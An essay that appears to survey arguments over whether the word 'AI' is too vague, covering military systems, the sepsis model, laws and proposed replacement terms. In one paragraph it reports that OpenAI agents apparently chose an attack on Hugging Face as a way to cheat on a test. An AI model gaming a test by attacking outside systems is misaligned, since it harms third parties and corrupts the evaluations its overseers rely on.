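| Common wording | The center's wording |
|---|---|
| Face recognition uses artificial intelligence | Tech companies use massive data sets to train algorithms to match images of faces |
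| Employers use AI to analyse workers' emotions | Employers use software advertised as able to label emotions from images, and its makers keep the method secret |
| States use AI to check who is claiming unemployment benefits | States contract with a company called ID.me, which uses Amazon's face-matching algorithm |
| Machine learning | Machine training |

Most of the improvement comes from the added facts, which writers could include without giving up the word "AI". But the guidelines require writers to find those facts or admit that they couldn't. A writer following them would describe the "AI-powered" translation at the Ohio emergency centre that Court and colleagues studied as software of unknown accuracy built on a Microsoft service.

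### Two military systems

*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) makes its case by surveying military systems, which range from missile guidance to aircraft maintenance and office email. It concludes that a criticism of one system will not always hold for another.

For example, they contrast two products for processing intelligence. Clearview AI sells face recognition and claims to have collected 10 billion images of faces, 2 billion of them from Russian social media. It has offered its services to Ukraine, where soldiers could use them to identify the dead or screen people at checkpoints. Primer sells software that, according to its marketing, picks out Russian speech from intercepted audio, translates it and summarizes it in bullet points.

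A common criticism of AI is that it misidentifies people, more often in some ethnic groups than in others. This is a serious worry about Clearview. The size of its collection makes it worse, because:

expected false matches = images searched × chance that a wrong image matches

If that chance is one in 10 million, a search of 2 billion images produces about 200 false matches for a single face, while a search of a list of 1,000 wanted people produces almost none. Primer's software doesn't analyze faces, so neither the criticism nor the calculation applies to it. Wood and colleagues worry that it may misinterpret local speech and flag a harmless expression as suspicious.

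But both systems learned from examples, and both may do badly on people or speech that were rare in those examples, so an army should test either one on the local population before relying on it. The contrast between the systems supports Wood and colleagues' cautious claim that criticisms of one kind of AI don't always apply to another, but not their stronger claim that people should "at no point" discuss, criticise or regulate AI as such.

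A specific criticism can also be a poor one. Wood and colleagues note that the makers of a South Korean anti-tank missile trained its targeting software on more than 800,000 frames. That is a little over nine hours of film at 24 frames a second, and they question whether it is enough. Running time is a poor measure of training data, because a network could learn far more from 800,000 pictures of different vehicles in different weather than from nine hours of one tank. Wood and colleagues accept that the developers probably chose the frames carefully.

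### Are the systems all separate?

Bender also objects that people use "AI" for many different programs, including ones that predict the shape of proteins, play chess, translate, recommend products and generate text. In her view, putting them under one name is part of the marketing, because it suggests a single technology that can learn to do anything. She writes that they are all separate systems, and that even those with similar components are "all purpose-built".

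That is no longer true of the leading language models. In 2026 a single model can write code, prove theorems, translate and act as an agent, all with the same weights, though its developer may have trained it on each of these skills.

Bender distinguishes three meanings of "general". In the first, a system works on new data of the kind it was trained on. In the second, an algorithm suits many tasks, although each system trained with it can do only one. In the third, researchers hope for a method that learns as flexibly as people do, a goal she considers harmful to science and society. The general models of 2026 go beyond the second meaning because one trained system does many tasks, whether or not it learns as flexibly as a person.

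Bender could reply that these models do have one purpose, which is to produce text. But programs, proofs and commands to other software are all text, so a buyer who knows that purpose still knows very little about what the model can't do.

Her description still fits many other systems. A bank's loan score can't translate a letter, and a program that predicts protein shapes can't assess a borrower. A general model may be able to run the protein program and explain the result, but the prediction's accuracy still depends on the protein program. Someone who hears that AI has proved a theorem has learned nothing about whether the bank's loan score is fair. General models may make it more tempting to judge one system by what another has done, because a single system now sometimes does all the impressive things in the news.

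### Three kinds of unclear meaning

In *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) agree that "AI" has no clear meaning but separate three problems that critics often treat as one.

| Kind of indeterminacy | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | One class of things that the word always refers to | On protest posters, "AI" can mean killer robots, surveillance cameras or chatbots |
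| Conceptual | Agreed conditions for counting as AI | South Korea's definition is based on imitating human thought, while the EU's mentions autonomy |
| Ontological | A common nature that all AI systems share | A regression formula for sepsis and a chatbot have little in common inside |

They point out that none of these problems logically implies the others. For example, a gardener can clearly define a weed as a plant growing where nobody wants it, although weeds have no common biology. Conversely, water was a single substance long before anyone could say what made it one.

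The three problems need different remedies. A speaker can fix the first by saying which system she means. Lawmakers can fix the second, at least for their own law, by writing a definition. Nobody can fix the third by choosing different words, but it may not need fixing. A town, for example, can order people to clear weeds without knowing what all weeds have in common.

### Categories defined by what a system does

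The category "AI" could still be useful even if AI systems have no common mechanism. People sort most of the things they make by purpose. Clocks may contain a pendulum, a spring or a quartz crystal, but a buyer can judge any clock by whether it keeps time.

Ferrario (2025), in *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, applies this idea to systems that use machine learning. On the theory he builds on, two artefacts belong to the same kind if they have the same function, so aeroplanes and rockets are both flying artefacts despite their different engineering. He describes a system's function with a formula such as "to predict X using Y". Adding detail gives a series of kinds, each inside the one before, which he writes as φ₁ ⊃ φ₂ ⊃ φ₃. The sepsis model shows how this works:

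| Kind | What a hospital can conclude from it |
|---|---|
| Predicts something | Compare its predictions with what happens |
| Predicts illness from patient records | Check whether doctors' own decisions are among the inputs |
| Predicts sepsis from patient records | Expect many false alarms, because sepsis is rare |
| Predicts sepsis with a regression formula | Read the weights to see what raises the score |

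Both versions of Epic's model belong to the third kind, and only the last row depends on how a model calculates its scores.

Ferrario's theory also partly supports the critics. "AI" is broader than even the broadest functions, such as prediction, and he considers those "too coarse" to be useful because they group medical scores with matchmaking and military targeting.

Some risks are nevertheless common to every system that learns from data. Ferrario says all such systems need retraining because the world changes after training. The sepsis model had this problem when COVID-19 arrived, and a chatbot has it when a court overturns a case in its training data. Such risks are a reason to have a word for learned systems, but a weaker reason for that word to include hand-written rules like Robodebt's. Officials have to update those rules when the law changes, but the rules never depended on a sample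 of past cases. Wood and colleagues also accept that many approaches to AI share some aspects of training, but point out that systems built from hand-written rules don't share them.

### Do laws about AI have to fail?

Luccioni and LaCroix argue that if "AI" doesn't refer to a unified class of technologies, laws meant to govern AI will "systematically (and necessarily) fail". But a law can cover technologies that work in different ways, as long as its definition is workable. The definition in the EU's AI Act is unclear in borderline cases, such as the disputed case of regression, but it clearly covers chatbots.

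Their own examples also suggest other reasons for failure. They consider an American executive order to have been outdated almost as soon as it took effect. It required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, which is a precise threshold, so vagueness about AI can't have been the problem. Canada's proposed AI law failed partly because it did not define the "high-impact systems" it was supposed to regulate. Replacing the word "AI" would not have supplied the clear list of uses that the law lacked.

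They also report that the AI Act, which has required companies to mark AI-generated content since August 2026, has led OpenAI and Anthropic to introduce watermarks. The benefit is limited so far because the two companies let only approved organisations use their detection tools. A better definition of AI would not solve this access problem.

Luccioni and LaCroix make exceptions for laws about particular applications, such as a British law against models that generate child sexual abuse material and a Colorado law on discrimination in hiring. So their objection is to laws that treat all AI alike, and few laws do. The AI Act bases most of its heavy duties on how AI is used. Williams and Winters (2025), in *Specific Terms for Specific Risks*, found that none of the American "AI bills" in the 2025 legislative session covered everything people call AI.

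Williams and Winters, who work for two American consumer and privacy groups, want lawmakers to start from a harm and describe the technology that causes it. For example, a law could require developers to test decision systems for accuracy and bias before selling them, or could ban chatbots from acting as therapists. The first rule would apply equally to a regression formula and a neural network. Williams and Winters add that nobody would put the same rules on children's bicycles and commercial aircraft, although both are vehicles. Lawmakers do regulate the two separately, but they didn't have to abolish the word "vehicle" to do so.

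Sorting by use works less well for a general model, because its developer can't know everything that customers will do with it. This is a good reason for laws to have some rules for general models as a group, as the AI Act does. Such rules apply to a model because it has a wide range of abilities, which most loan-scoring and sepsis models lack.

### Protest and the companies' story

Objections to the word "AI" are partly political. Suchman (2023), in *The uncontroversial 'thingness' of AI*, asks how people came to treat AI as a single thing, even while they argue about it. She warns that critics who don't challenge this assumption may help to sustain it. She accepts that the technologies exist, and wants people to look at where particular ones are used and what they do. Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat (2025), in *Creating certainty where there is none*, examined public statements by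 influential technology commentators and found that they describe AI as acting by itself, which obscures the people who develop it.

Luccioni and LaCroix extend this argument to protests against AI. They argue that activists who attack AI as one powerful, independent force are repeating what its makers want investors to believe. When a company warns that its product could end civilisation, it is also advertising how powerful the product is.

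Their best example is about climate change. In a 2026 interview, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that the world would burn much more fossil fuel in the next four or five years, and that people who want a sustainable future should "lean into AI". Luccioni and LaCroix reply that the systems most useful for studying the climate, new materials or biodiversity are mainly small predictive models, while large language models are driving the construction of data centres. If they are right, Huang is crediting large language models with the benefits of small predictive ones. General models may come to do more of this scientific work, but Huang would then need evidence about those models.

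The evidence that protest helps the companies is weaker. Luccioni and LaCroix don't measure whether demonstrations raise companies' share prices or lead to lighter laws, but they report that places from San Francisco to Thailand have temporarily stopped building data centres amid public opposition, an outcome the companies didn't want. In Luccioni and LaCroix's favour, data centres are a specific target, and protesters could demand a halt to them without settling what AI is. A warning that suits a company's marketing may still be correct, and checking it requires examining the systems it is about.

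The rule that only people act can also hide important facts. Luccioni and LaCroix object that talk of "rogue" agents made the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face look like a quirk of the technology rather than a security failure by OpenAI. They are right that OpenAI is responsible for what it runs. But a report that mentioned only OpenAI's staff would leave out that the agents had apparently chosen the attack as a way to cheat on a test, which engineers need to know to prevent another attack.

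### The case for keeping a broad word

Procaccia, a computer scientist at Harvard, defended the term "AI" in *Beware of Geeks Bearing AI Gifts* (2019). A former employee of Dynamic Yield, which McDonald's had bought, had written that the company's "AI-powered" platform had nothing to do with AI, and that the word was so vague that people could defend any use of it. Procaccia agreed that "AI" is broad and "a bit of a misnomer", but argued that it is still meaningful because the areas of AI research share a vocabulary that lets ideas spread from one to another.

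He gives the example of A\*, an algorithm that researchers developed in the 1960s to help a robot called Shakey find its way around obstacles. At each step, A\* adds two numbers for every place the robot could explore next:

estimated total = distance from the start + estimated distance to the goal

Suppose one doorway is 4 metres from the start and about 9 from the goal, and another is 6 metres from the start and about 5 from the goal. The totals are 13 and 11, so A\* explores the second doorway first. The same method can solve a sliding-tile puzzle if distance is measured in moves. Researchers who thought of robots and puzzles as unrelated might have taken longer to notice this. KataGo, a later example of combining ideas, uses a trained network to guide a search.

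In *The Language Labyrinth*, Rehak (2021) replies that specialist terms do no harm while specialists use them among themselves, but cause trouble when they reach politics and the press, where people don't know the terms' limits. The vocabulary that helps people design algorithms doesn't help a benefit claimant understand why the office refused her.

Bender accepts that AI is the name of a research field, but she asks researchers to stop using the term for their own work. In *Calling All Mad Scientists* (2025), a newsletter post, she told scientists that whenever they call statistical modelling "AI", they lend their credibility to Elon Musk and DOGE, the team that used a language model to review veterans' contracts. Whether the term has this effect is an empirical question, but an official who has heard of AI's success in biology might expect the same success from a script that reads contracts.

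The two sides are closer than they seem. "Medicine" is a useful name for a field, but it doesn't describe what is in a pill. Procaccia likewise wants investors and journalists to make any company that calls itself "AI-powered" explain what its technology is, so he doesn't think the label is enough to describe a product.

*Artificial Intelligence as Monism* (2026) defends unity in a more extreme form, arguing that nobody can meaningfully divide AI into parts such as data and algorithms. That claim is hard to reconcile with how people repair these systems. Epic, for example, improved its sepsis model by changing both the formula and the training data.

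### Would new words help?

Critics have suggested several replacements for "AI". Luccioni and LaCroix mention Stefano Quintarelli's proposal, "Systematic Approaches to Learning Algorithms and Machine Inferences", or SALAMI, but object that it makes the research sound more systematic than it is. Bender and Inie (2026) use "probabilistic automation systems" in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*. Williams and Winters prefer "automated systems", which has the advantage of covering Robodebt. But their list of such systems also includes phone navigation, spam filters and chatbots, so the new term would remove the suggestion of intelligence without being any more precise.

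Dropping the term "AI" might be worth doing, but new names have connotations too. Langer and colleagues found that a "sophisticated statistical model" can seem fairer than "artificial intelligence", so a seller could use the more technical name to make a bad product sound fair. Tucker cites interviews in which people thought of "predictive algorithms", a more specific term than "AI", as a kind of divination. Precise terms can also attract hype. Procaccia recalls that shares in the drinks company Long Island Iced Tea rose 289 per cent after it renamed itself Long Blockchain.

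The narrower terms have problems too. In *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) point out that "language model" may suggest to non-specialists that the system captures what words mean, which is disputed. They cite advice to avoid the term in scientific papers and name the underlying architecture instead. This would make papers more exact, but it wouldn't tell a user how often a model guesses, since models of similar design can differ greatly. In *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, Bent (2025) makes a similar complaint about "agent". Bent would keep the word, set minimum requirements for using it, and describe each system by features such as its autonomy and the complexity of its goals.

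Wood and colleagues recommend terms such as "large language model" and "computer vision system", but another of their contrasts shows that "language model" can still cover products that fail in different ways. The American defence department's GAMECHANGER uses a language model mainly to find documents among its policies. The German army's iFinder also searches documents, but it includes a chatbot that writes answers. If GAMECHANGER finds the wrong policy, the reader can see which policy it is. If iFinder replaces a legal term with a near synonym, the answer may look right but be legally wrong.

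iFinder's maker claims that its chatbot can't hallucinate because it works from validated documents. Wood and colleagues rightly reject this, but they go on to say that everything a language model writes is a hallucination, and that some hallucinations happen to be true. Used this way, the word no longer helps anyone distinguish an invented regulation from a real one. They also treat language models as one group when they say that such models have no models of the world, the kind of general statement they want others to avoid about AI.

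Narayanan and Kapoor keep the word "AI", even in the title of their book, and ask people to say which kind they mean. Experiments by Longoni and colleagues give this approach some support, since people generalised less when given a note about how systems differ, even though the word "algorithm" stayed the same. iFinder's screen could carry a similar note that the chatbot writes its own summary of a regulation, and that officers should open the regulation itself before acting.
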